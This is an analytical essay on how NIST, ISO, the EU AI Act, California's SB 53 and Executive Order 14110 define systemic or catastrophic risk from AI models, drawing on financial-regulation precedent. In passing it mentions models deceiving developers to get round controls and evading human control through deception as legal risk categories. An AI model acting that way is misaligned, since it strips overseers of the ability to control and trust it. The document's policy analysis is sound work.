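# Defining systemic risk from AI models: NIST, other standards bodies and the alignment of definitions across jurisdictions

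## What a definition of systemic risk decides, and who writes it

In AI law, systemic risk is the risk that a highly capable general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, harms a market or a society, not only its users. The European Union wrote the term into its AI Act in 2024. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the developers of the most advanced models, uses "catastrophic risk" instead, as does New York's law, and other texts use "severe" risk. The meanings of these terms largely overlap, but each legislature set its own conditions, so a company that offers one model in the EU, California and New York has to check it against all three sets.

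### What hangs on the wording

In the EU, the definition helps determine which providers have heavier duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model counts as one "with systemic risk", *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires its provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its hardware against attack.

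California's SB 53 differs in that its definition of catastrophic risk shapes what developers must do, but not which models and developers the law covers. In the text, available in a public archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The statute also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

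The definitions also determine which harms a developer must look for. The EU's definition covers harm to health and safety, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. California's covers only single incidents of three listed kinds that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer whose model might discriminate against millions of job applicants may therefore have to assess that risk under the EU's law but not under California's.

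Incident reporting depends on the definition less directly. The AI Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", and a single death is enough to meet its definition in *Article 3*. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, "without undue delay". California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident refer to catastrophic risk. One is harm that results when such a risk materialises, and the other is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. If California's legislature narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, developers would therefore have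 to report fewer events.

### Risk, risk types, thresholds and tolerance

People debating the definition of systemic risk often conflate four things: a definition of risk, a list of risk types, a threshold for which models are covered, and a level of risk judged unacceptable.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar definition. These definitions establish what to measure, but they apply to a faulty toaster as well as an engineered pandemic, so on their own they don't identify particular models or harms. A list of risk types identifies harms but doesn't measure how likely or severe they are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

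A threshold for covered models determines which companies have duties. For AI models, it is usually set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it is a rough guide to danger. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise the AI Act for building the threshold into its definition of systemic risk. Their examples include image generators well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls. They accept that a legislature may have good reasons to confine duties to the biggest models, such as sparing small firms, drawing a clear line and focusing enforcement where it is most useful. They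 want the Act to state those reasons as policy choices, separate from the definition. That seems right, because otherwise a regulator that raises the threshold appears to have found that the models below the new line are safe.

A developer should not release a model, or should withdraw it, once its risk reaches a level judged unacceptable. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 sets that level for these models. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives no figure for how much remaining risk is too much. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the Act as letting providers choose which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish how they do so.

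A hypothetical case shows how the four differ. Suppose evaluators estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 100 people. The definition of risk requires them to consider the probability and the death toll together. The list includes biological weapons, and the model is covered by the law because it meets the compute threshold. None of this settles whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is tolerable, and under both laws the developer makes that judgment first.

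Some of the four are also easier to change than others. The European Commission lists the compute threshold among the parts of the AI Act that it may adapt, and it can do so without a new act of the European Parliament and Council. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", taking into account, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". That list of terms does not include "catastrophic risk". California has therefore given outside standards some influence over who falls under its law, but the legislature still decides which harms the law means.

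### Standards bodies

A standard is a document that sets out shared terms, methods or requirements for a field. The organisations that write standards for AI differ in who belongs to them, who can give them instructions, and what happens to a company that ignores their work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the US measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. The guide *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency that coordinates the government's work on standards under a 1995 law but has no control over other agencies in that work. Elham Tabassi, then the head of its programme on trustworthy AI, gave Congress the same account in 2023. Tabassi's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* called NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) voluntary, although Congress had ordered NIST to produce it. *The Evolving AI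 Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a NIST presentation (Schlenoff, 2026), still called the framework a "voluntary resource" and the agency a "neutral convener". NIST also runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations and has begun publishing "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up the writing of standards. It does not have sole authority over the terms the federal government uses. In September 2026, the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

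The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations whose members are national bodies, one per country. The American member of ISO is ANSI, a private non-profit organisation. Experts whom the members nominate draft a text in committee, and the members comment and vote. They aim for consensus, which here means that no important party sustains an objection, so it doesn't require unanimity. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI dates from 2017. Reaching consensus takes time. Schlenoff noted in 2026 that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, though companies had been deploying them since 2024.

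CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they too have national members. Unlike ISO and IEC, they are tied to EU law. The Commission can ask them for a standard that supports a particular piece of legislation, and the result may become a "harmonised standard". A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it complies with the legal duties the standard covers. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

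Companies must obey the law, but no authority can fine them merely for ignoring a voluntary standard. A standard can still gain legal weight while remaining voluntary, as happens through the European presumption and through SB 53. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it incorporates national and international standards, and then to comply with that framework. A company that writes the AI RMF into its framework is therefore legally answerable for following it, at least until it amends the framework.

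A legislature can go further and use definition by reference, in which a law takes the meaning of a term from an outside document. The AI Act already does this with other EU laws. For instance, it takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from a 2022 directive. Referring to a NIST or ISO text instead would let an unelected body decide part of what the law means.

Countries that take their definitions from a common source can also inherit its flaws. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and traced most official definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. This borrowing brought countries' definitions closer together, but it also spread the OECD's unclear boundary between a model and the system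 around it. That boundary can determine who is at fault when something goes wrong. In a Chinese case over obscene output from the AlienChat app, the court held the app's developers responsible, not the maker of the underlying model.

### From bank runs to online platforms

The word "systemic" came to AI from finance, where it describes a failure in one part that damages the whole. During the bank runs of the 1930s, the collapse of local banks set off failures across the financial system. According to Hacker and colleagues, the term entered policy debate around 1990. The 2008 financial crisis made it central to regulation.

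In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 asked how to tell which institutions, markets and instruments were systemically important. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates national regulators) replied that October. They found that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic risk. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defined it as "a risk of disruption to financial services" that arises from "an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy".

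This definition excludes a fall in share prices that leaves households poorer, unless it also disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks until they stop lending. It also excludes a disruption that stays inside the financial sector. The definition rests on the idea of an externality: a bank weighs risk against return for itself and has little reason to count the losses its failure would impose on everyone else. To judge how much a given institution matters, the report proposed three criteria: size, substitutability (whether others could take over its services) and interconnectedness. A clearing house can be small and still be critical because no other institution can take over its services at short notice.

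The report also warned against drawing a fixed line between systemic and non-systemic firms. Such a line would miss threats, because in a panic the failure of an otherwise unimportant firm can start a general loss of confidence. Very precise criteria would also invite firms to game them. AI legislators, by contrast, have set fixed compute thresholds.

Other bodies later used much the same wording as the 2009 definition. *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), repeats it almost word for word. The British regulator's version, in the FCA's *systemic risk*, is similar but adds harm to the financial system itself to harm to the real economy. An EU regulation of 2010 added "the internal market", an early instance of the market language that later appeared in the AI Act. Finance therefore offers a precedent for a shared definition, but a limited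 one, because the report left national authorities to judge which firms were systemic, and a list of systemically important banks had to be agreed separately.

The EU carried the term over to technology in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Palumbo points out that the Act doesn't define systemic risk. The Act sets a threshold of 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The text from the Council of the European Union lists its four categories of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and personal well-being. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires providers to assess these risks at least once a year. The risks they cover can look remote from banking. Those in the first official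 overview include counterfeit cosmetics and dangerous toys, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by Poland's communications regulator, UKE.

The word "systemic" has become ambiguous. It can mean that a risk comes from a large technical system, such as a recommendation algorithm with millions of users, or that it threatens a social system, such as elections. Palumbo thinks EU law covers both meanings, but admits that no accepted theory explains when harm to many individuals becomes harm to a system.

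The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) and ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. California's definition is instead based on casualties and dollar losses. A standards body might offer both a common wording, as the IMF and its partners did for finance in 2009. But a definition for AI models also has to help decide what particular companies must do in each jurisdiction, which the 2009 text left to national judgement. Can one definition, based on a standard, serve several jurisdictions?

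## How ISO and NIST described risk, 2018 to 2024

The standards bodies wrote their definition of risk for managers. ISO meant it to work equally well for a factory, a charity or a bank, and wrote it years before any legislature had a law on advanced AI models. NIST adapted the definition for AI in 2023 and kept it mostly general. By 2024 NIST was also publishing lists of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it had still not defined systemic or catastrophic risk.

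### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2018). An effect is a deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the notes to the definition. According to the notes, people usually express a risk through its sources, the events that might follow, and the consequences and likelihood of those events.

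Suppose a hospital wants a report on every X-ray within a day and buys an AI tool to read them. The hospital doesn't know how the tool will perform on its patients. The tool may beat the target, or it may miss fractures, so that patients come back and the queue grows. ISO counts both possibilities as risk because both depart from the plan.

Under ISO's definition, harm to outsiders counts as a risk only if it would upset one of the organisation's objectives. It often would, because most companies want to avoid lawsuits, and ISO's 2009 vocabulary, quoted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, mentions health, safety and environmental goals alongside financial ones. But the organisation chooses its own objectives, and a legislature worried about pandemics or blackouts can't leave that choice to the company. ISO's newer vocabulary, ISO 31073 (ISO, 2022), covers "risks faced by organizations"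 and accepts that specialists may need to replace its terms with those of their own discipline. Legislators who write their own definition of systemic risk are therefore not going against ISO's advice.

Two later standards apply this approach to AI. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, offers guidance to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, and any organisation can adapt it to its own context (ISO/IEC, 2023). It builds on ISO 31000 and adds concerns specific to AI, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page for the European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). That edition would give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

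ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements, so an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. It belongs to the same family of management-system standards as ISO 9001, the better-known standard on quality. The family defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and ERA's glossary adds "on objectives" to match ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses harm to the public mainly through a separate requirement that companies assess what their AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. A certificate shows that a company has a working procedure for this assessment, but not that the risk from any of its models is low. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 31000 sets a level above which a risk counts as catastrophic.

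### NIST's composite measure

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST cites ISO 31000 for the point that consequences can be positive or negative. For negative consequences, it also draws on a 2016 circular from the White House budget office and describes risk as a function of an event's likelihood and the harm it would do. This is closer to ISO's 2009 vocabulary than to the 2018 guide. In a note in the 2009 text, ISO observed that people often express risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood.

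NIST's definition no longer mentions objectives. It covers harm to people, organisations, society and the planet, whether or not the company responsible has any objective concerning them. A video app, for example, can meet all its owner's objectives while causing teenagers to lose sleep. NIST's definition covers the lost sleep directly, but ISO's covers it only if the company has made its users' health an objective. For a legislature interested in harm to the public, NIST's version is the better starting point.

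NIST groups its examples of harm under people, organisations and ecosystems. *Framing AI risks*, a summary of the scheme, shows that each group is broad. Harm to people ranges from the loss of one person's civil liberties to discrimination against a whole population. Harm to organisations includes damage to their operations or reputation, security breaches and financial loss. "Ecosystem" includes the natural environment, the global financial system and supply chains. This brings NIST close to the financial regulators' idea of a failure in one part that damages the whole, but NIST gives no threshold for how much of a supply chain has to fail.

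The framework divides a company's work on risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At a developer whose model writes software for electricity networks, leaders would govern by assigning responsibilities and setting policy. Staff would map the risks by describing how customers will use the model and estimating the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. They would measure the risks by choosing tests, starting with the most significant risks, and recording any risk they cannot test for. They would manage the risks by deciding whether to go ahead, and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. NIST advises companies to repeat this work as a model and its uses change, and says that the actions are not a checklist.

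### "Systemic" and "catastrophic" in the AI RMF

NIST applies "systemic" to risk only once in the framework, in the executive summary, where it describes AI risks with four pairs of opposites. One pair is "systemic or localized", and the others concern time span, probability and impact. The contrast with "localized" suggests that "systemic" refers to how far a harm spreads, since its size has a separate pair. On that reading, a fault that makes thousands of shops' chatbots misstate their opening hours would be a systemic but minor risk, while an explosion at one chemical plant would be localised but severe. NIST doesn't confirm this reading or give any criteria for distinguishing systemic risks from localised ones. Elsewhere in the framework, it uses "systemic" only to describe bias in datasets, in organisations' practices or in society at large.

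NIST had been more direct in an earlier concept paper for the framework, where it named AI effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as a particular challenge. It recommended attention to the combined risk from unlikely but very damaging effects, and to alignment (making sure that increasingly powerful systems act as people intend), in order to deal with "catastrophic risks to society". The final framework lacks this recommendation. NIST kept all four adjectives but paired each with its opposite, so the sentence now describes the variety of risks instead of one dangerous kind.

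The framework still covers large-scale harm. Commenters from UC Berkeley had welcomed a passage in the second draft about unintended consequences for individuals and society. In the final version, NIST notes that AI risks can be "bigger than an enterprise, span organizations, and lead to societal impacts". But it adds that this is also true of traditional software, so the sentence can't be used to define what is special about advanced AI.

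"Catastrophic" also appears once, in the advice on priorities. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: where significant harm is imminent, where severe harm is already happening, and where "catastrophic risks are present". In such cases, it says, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This is the most forceful instruction in the document, but a developer would have trouble knowing when to follow it, because NIST does not say how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". A risk is a possibility, so arguably any chance above zero counts, and the instruction would then stop work on any model that might, however improbably, help someone make a weapon.

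NIST was generally willing to define terms. It wanted the framework to offer a common language for AI risk, including "taxonomy, terminology, definitions", and it defined reliability, accuracy, robustness and residual risk, mostly with wording from ISO. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a slide presentation with the same title as the framework, has a page of "key terminology" with two entries, "AI systems" and "risk". The AI RMF does not define "systemic risk" or "catastrophic risk", so a law that relied on it for the meaning of either term would have no definition to adopt.

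### Who decides how much risk is too much

Apart from those three examples of unacceptable risk, NIST lets others decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines, drawing on ISO's vocabulary, as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition includes the organisation's objectives, which NIST's definition of risk leaves out. A company may therefore have to count harm to all of society when it estimates a risk, but it compares the result with its own willingness to bear that risk for its own objectives.

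NIST leaves risk tolerance open because, it says, what is acceptable varies with how a system is used and changes as policies and social norms change. It tells organisations to follow any limits already set by laws, regulators or professional bodies, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where no limits exist. Hardly any limits existed for frontier models in early 2023. NIST also asks companies to show that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within their tolerance. A company that tolerates more risk can more easily meet the second condition. NIST concedes that, while questions about tolerance remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be usable in some contexts.

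NIST also admits that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. Laboratory results may not match real use. A developer often doesn't know what its customers will do with a model, and customers may not know how the developer tested it. A system's inner workings can be opaque. Where AI replaces human work, evaluators need a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. NIST warns that a company's failure to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is either high or low. This warning matters most for catastrophes, which have few precedents from which to estimate their probability.

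### Two risks with the same expected loss

Suppose the developer of the electricity model faces two risks. Each year there is a 1-in-10 chance that a billing fault costs customers $10 million, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that faulty control software blacks out a region at a cost of $1 billion. Multiplying probability by magnitude, the usual way to combine them, gives the expected loss, which is the average cost per year over a very long period. The expected loss is $1 million for both the billing fault (0.1 × $10 million) and the blackout (0.001 × $1 billion).

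| | Billing fault | Regional blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 65% | 1% |
| Expected loss per year to a company that can pay at most $100 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Years without an event needed to rule out a higher yearly chance, with 95% confidence | 29 | about 3,000 |

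The two risks have the same expected loss, although only the blackout is anything like a catastrophe. A company could plan for the billing fault, because it will probably happen within ten years and most large firms could absorb the cost. The blackout will probably not happen in that time, but if it does, it could ruin the company and leave others to bear most of the damage. If the company can pay at most $100 million, its own expected loss from the blackout is only a tenth of its expected loss from the billing fault. A manager who considers only the company's finances would then put more effort into preventing the billing fault. The financial regulators identified the same externality in banks. NIST's definition corrects for it by including society's losses, but still rates the two risks as equal.

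NIST calls risk "a function of" harm and likelihood but doesn't specify the function, so analysts don't have to multiply the two. An analyst who wanted to give large losses extra weight could square the loss before multiplying, and the blackout would then score 100 times as high as the billing fault. The AI RMF doesn't say whether to do this, so two companies could give the same model different scores while both using NIST's definition correctly. Even a weighted score only ranks the risks. To define a class of catastrophic risks, someone has to choose a minimum size of harm, as California's legislature later did with its figures for deaths and damage.

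The rare event is also much harder to measure. If the billing fault hasn't happened for 29 years, the company can be 95% confident that its yearly chance is no more than 1 in 10. To be equally confident from past experience that the yearly chance of a blackout is no more than 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. Several networks running the same software could accumulate those years together, but developers replace models long before that happens. Estimates for catastrophic risks therefore have to come from tests of what a model can do and from expert judgement about who might use it.

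### A process for organisations

A defender of NIST would reply that the critics are treating a management process as if it were a legal test. The AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST designed it for any organisation, sector and use. NIST aimed to make it "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations can use it under whatever legal regime applies to them. A bank and a video game maker could hardly use the same figure for a catastrophic loss. NIST also expected users to fill in the detail through "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring, or to a technology used across many sectors, such as large language models.

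The reply is right about what NIST was trying to do. The expected-loss example doesn't show that the AI RMF is a bad guide for managers, because someone who maps both risks properly will see that one of them could destroy the company, whatever their expected losses. A regulator, however, has to tell a company which risks fall under the law and be able to defend that in court. NIST also tells organisations to look to the law for their risk criteria and tolerance, so if the law refers them back to the AI RMF, neither supplies them. The US state laws that reward companies for following the AI RMF avoid this problem as long as they use it as a procedure and define the harm themselves.

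### The dual-use foundation model

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it could help people do. The model had to perform well at tasks that posed a "serious risk" to national security, the national economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it did. It also had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning patterns from the data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and be useful in a wide range of contexts.

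The order gave three examples of such abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Technical safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. This was sensible because users can sometimes get round safeguards, and anyone who can download a model can try to remove them by further training.

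An evaluator can apply this kind of definition without estimating the yearly probability of a disaster. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task by giving a harmless version of the task to two groups, one with the model and one without, and comparing the results. The definition left much to judgement, because the order set no threshold of deaths or damage for a "serious" risk and gave the three dangers as examples, not a complete list.

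The order required companies to report to the government on their dual-use foundation models. Until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. California used the 10^26 figure two years later. The compute figures determined who had to report but were not part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Hacker and colleagues want this kind of separation in the EU's AI Act.

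### NIST's list of generative AI risks

The order also directed NIST, among other tasks, to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. By April 2024, 180 days after the order, NIST had released four draft publications, according to National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024). NIST put the new material in separate documents and did not change the framework's text, although the article describes this as an update to the AI RMF.

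NIST published the final companion, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), on July 26, 2024. It identifies 12 risks and is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. Four of the risks concern what a model can help people do or produce: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, breaches of information security, violent or hateful content, and obscene or abusive content. Two others are confabulation, the confident production of false statements, and information integrity, which covers disinformation. The remaining six are data privacy, harmful bias, intellectual property, environmental impacts, users' unhealthy or mistaken reliance on AI, and problems with components from other suppliers.

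The Profile is much more specific than the AI RMF, but NIST did not rank the 12 risks or mark any as catastrophic. Weapons information is on the same list as copyright. The list suits a company deciding what to check, and the Profile includes about 35 pages of suggested actions for such a company. It would be a poor definition of systemic risk, because it would cover a model that sometimes invents a citation.

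The Profile comes closest to discussing systemic risk when it distinguishes between levels of risk. A risk can arise in a single model, in a particular application, or across an "ecosystem" beyond any one system or organisation. NIST's examples of ecosystem risks include an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model. If ten banks use one model to screen loan applicants, someone it wrongly rejects at the first bank is likely to be wrongly rejected at the other nine, and no single bank would see the pattern in its own records. This idea is closer to the financial meaning of "systemic" than anything in the AI RMF, but NIST treats ecosystem scale as a feature that a risk may have and attaches no special duties to it.

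NIST also limited the Profile to risks for which it saw existing evidence, and left out what it called speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Evasion of human control, one of the three dangers in the executive order, has no entry of its own. A law that adopted the list in 2024 would have had the same gap until NIST revised the list or legislators amended the law.

### The draft guidelines on misuse

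A third set of documents dealt only with dual-use foundation models. The US AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit now called CAISI, released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The drafts concern deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They advise developers to anticipate likely misuse before training a model, protect the model from theft, and measure how much it would help an attacker. They also advise developers to release a model only once they are satisfied that the risk is under control, and to watch for misuse afterwards.

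The second draft emphasizes "marginal" risk, the danger a model adds to what an attacker could already do with textbooks, search engines or other models. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 6 in 100 can with the model as well. The marginal effect is one more success per 100 novices. NIST returned to the idea in late 2026, with a draft on how to evaluate such "uplift".

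Marginal risk helps a developer judge one release, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If each new model is acceptable as long as it is only a little riskier than the last, small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. In the example, ten models that each added one success per 100 would triple the novices' success rate, from 5% to 15%. A systemic definition would need to account for that total, as NIST's early concept paper had suggested by recommending attention to combined risks.

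The AI Safety Institute concentrated on misuse, which let it give much more practical advice than the AI RMF contains. This focus left out accidents and models that act against their developers' wishes without any human attacker. Between January 2023 and January 2025, NIST became far more precise about which dangers to look for, but its guidelines still let developers decide how much risk was too much.

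### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, days after the second draft on misuse came out. The federal definition of a dual-use foundation model and the reporting duty that depended on it lost their force. The AI RMF did not rest on the order, since Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST kept the Generative AI Profile in circulation. In a January 2025 copy of its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), NIST explained that it had developed the Profile partly to fulfil the order. A June 2026 copy of the same page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still includes the Profile but no longer mentions the order.

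The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 then told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the AI RMF itself, according to a NIST notice above the online version of the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023). The main target appears to be the material on diversity, which includes a category of actions on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The framework doesn't mention misinformation or climate change, although it recommends that companies assess the environmental impact of training and running models. The Generative AI Profile covers disinformation.

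The requested edits would change which harms NIST draws to companies' attention, but not its definition of risk, and they would not add a definition of "systemic" or "catastrophic". They do affect the case for basing a law on the AI RMF. NIST had said it would develop the framework through an open, consensus-driven process, yet a change of president was enough to put some of its subjects up for removal. If a legislature in Brussels or Sacramento tied its definition to whichever version of the AI RMF is current, it would have no say in the next such change. It could instead refer to the January 2023 text, but it would then miss any improvements.

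The revision has been slow. NIST had originally planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among its future work. On its web page in June 2026, the agency said that the revision was under way and announced a plan for a new profile on critical infrastructure. The companion Playbook of suggested actions will be updated after the framework, according to a notice in its *Map* section. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main page on the subject despite its date, still listed the framework under its old name. By early December NIST had not published a revised version, so the January 2023 text remained current.

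## The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, 2024

While NIST left "systemic" undefined, the EU's legislators wrote a definition into the AI Act, late and in some haste. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes how ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the European Commission had proposed the Act, so negotiators had to fit general-purpose models into a law designed around particular uses of AI. They settled on a one-sentence definition, Article 3(65), and separate rules for deciding which models have the heavier duties, but the definition and the rules do not fully match.

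### The definition, clause by clause

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, security, health, safety or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

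Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those recorded in "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Carey calls this definition recursive because a capability counts as high-impact only by comparison with the models that exist at the time. The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or how close another model has to come to them.

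The word "specific" causes more trouble. Hacker and colleagues find three possible meanings:

- If a whole kind of risk has to be specific to the best models, almost nothing qualifies. Older models can help with cyberattacks and disinformation too.
- If the level of risk has to be specific, a risk qualifies when the best models make the harm markedly more likely or more severe than weaker models do.
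- If the risk only has to come from abilities that the best models possess, even if every other model shares them, then ordinary text generation is enough. False statements and large-scale discrimination could both qualify.

They would prefer an open definition, but conclude that the law as written supports the reading based on levels. The Act defines risk through probability and severity, which vary by degree. It also measures high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense for abilities that all models have.

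This reading has some odd results. Suppose a new model and a three-year-old one both rank women below equally qualified men in 8% of comparisons. The discrimination could affect millions of people, but it would not be a systemic risk, because the new model is no worse than the old one. By contrast, if the old model enabled 1 novice in 100 to complete a step in making a pathogen and the new one enabled 10 in 100, that risk would be specific to the new model. Under this reading, a model is compared only with less capable models. The comparison for marginal risk, a similar idea in NIST's drafts on misuse, also includes textbooks and search engines.

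The reference to the "Union market" is awkward because, read literally, the definition counts harm to fundamental rights only if it significantly affects the market. A model that helped someone suppress turnout in an election could badly damage democracy with very little effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the wording may stem from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. They favour a broader interpretation, in which rights are part of the market because EU law shapes the market around them, but they admit that the wording doesn't settle the matter. The Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but no such condition. The phrase also ties the definition to the EU, so a legislature elsewhere would have to change it to use the definition.

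Under the definition, a significant market impact can come from either a model's reach or its negative effects. Reach alone could be enough if, for example, half of Europe's accounting software depended on one model and its failure would stop companies paying their staff. Negative effects on areas such as health and rights need not have happened yet, since "reasonably foreseeable" effects also count.

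The last condition concerns the chain of companies that build products on a model. If 400 companies put the same model into their software, a flaw in it reaches the customers of all 400. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, as opposed to the horizontal spread of a post among a platform's users. They treat the clause as a separate condition that every systemic risk must meet, and they put an "and" before it when quoting the definition. The official English text has no "and", so the clause could instead describe only the negative effects. A risk based on reach would then not have to meet it.

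Weapons don't fit well with the condition that a risk can spread through the value chain. If one person uses a developer's own chatbot to make a pathogen, the pathogen spreads through people, not through products built on the model. A regulator could answer that the dangerous ability passes into every such product, even if only one user ever exploits it. The legislators probably intended this reading, since their list of examples includes biological weapons.

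### Beside NIST's definition

Article 3(65) specifies no probability, number of deaths or amount of damage. It includes probability only through the word "risk", which Article 3(2) defines much as NIST describes negative risks. Article 3(65) adds conditions that NIST's definition lacks.

| | NIST's AI RMF | AI Act, Article 3(65), read with 3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Part of the measure | Part of the word "risk", with no minimum |
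| Size of harm | Part of the measure, with no minimum | "Significant" impact, with no figure |
| Positive consequences | Count as risk | Do not count |
| Source | Any event | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models |
| Place | Anywhere | The EU market |
| Spread | Not a condition | "At scale across the value chain" |

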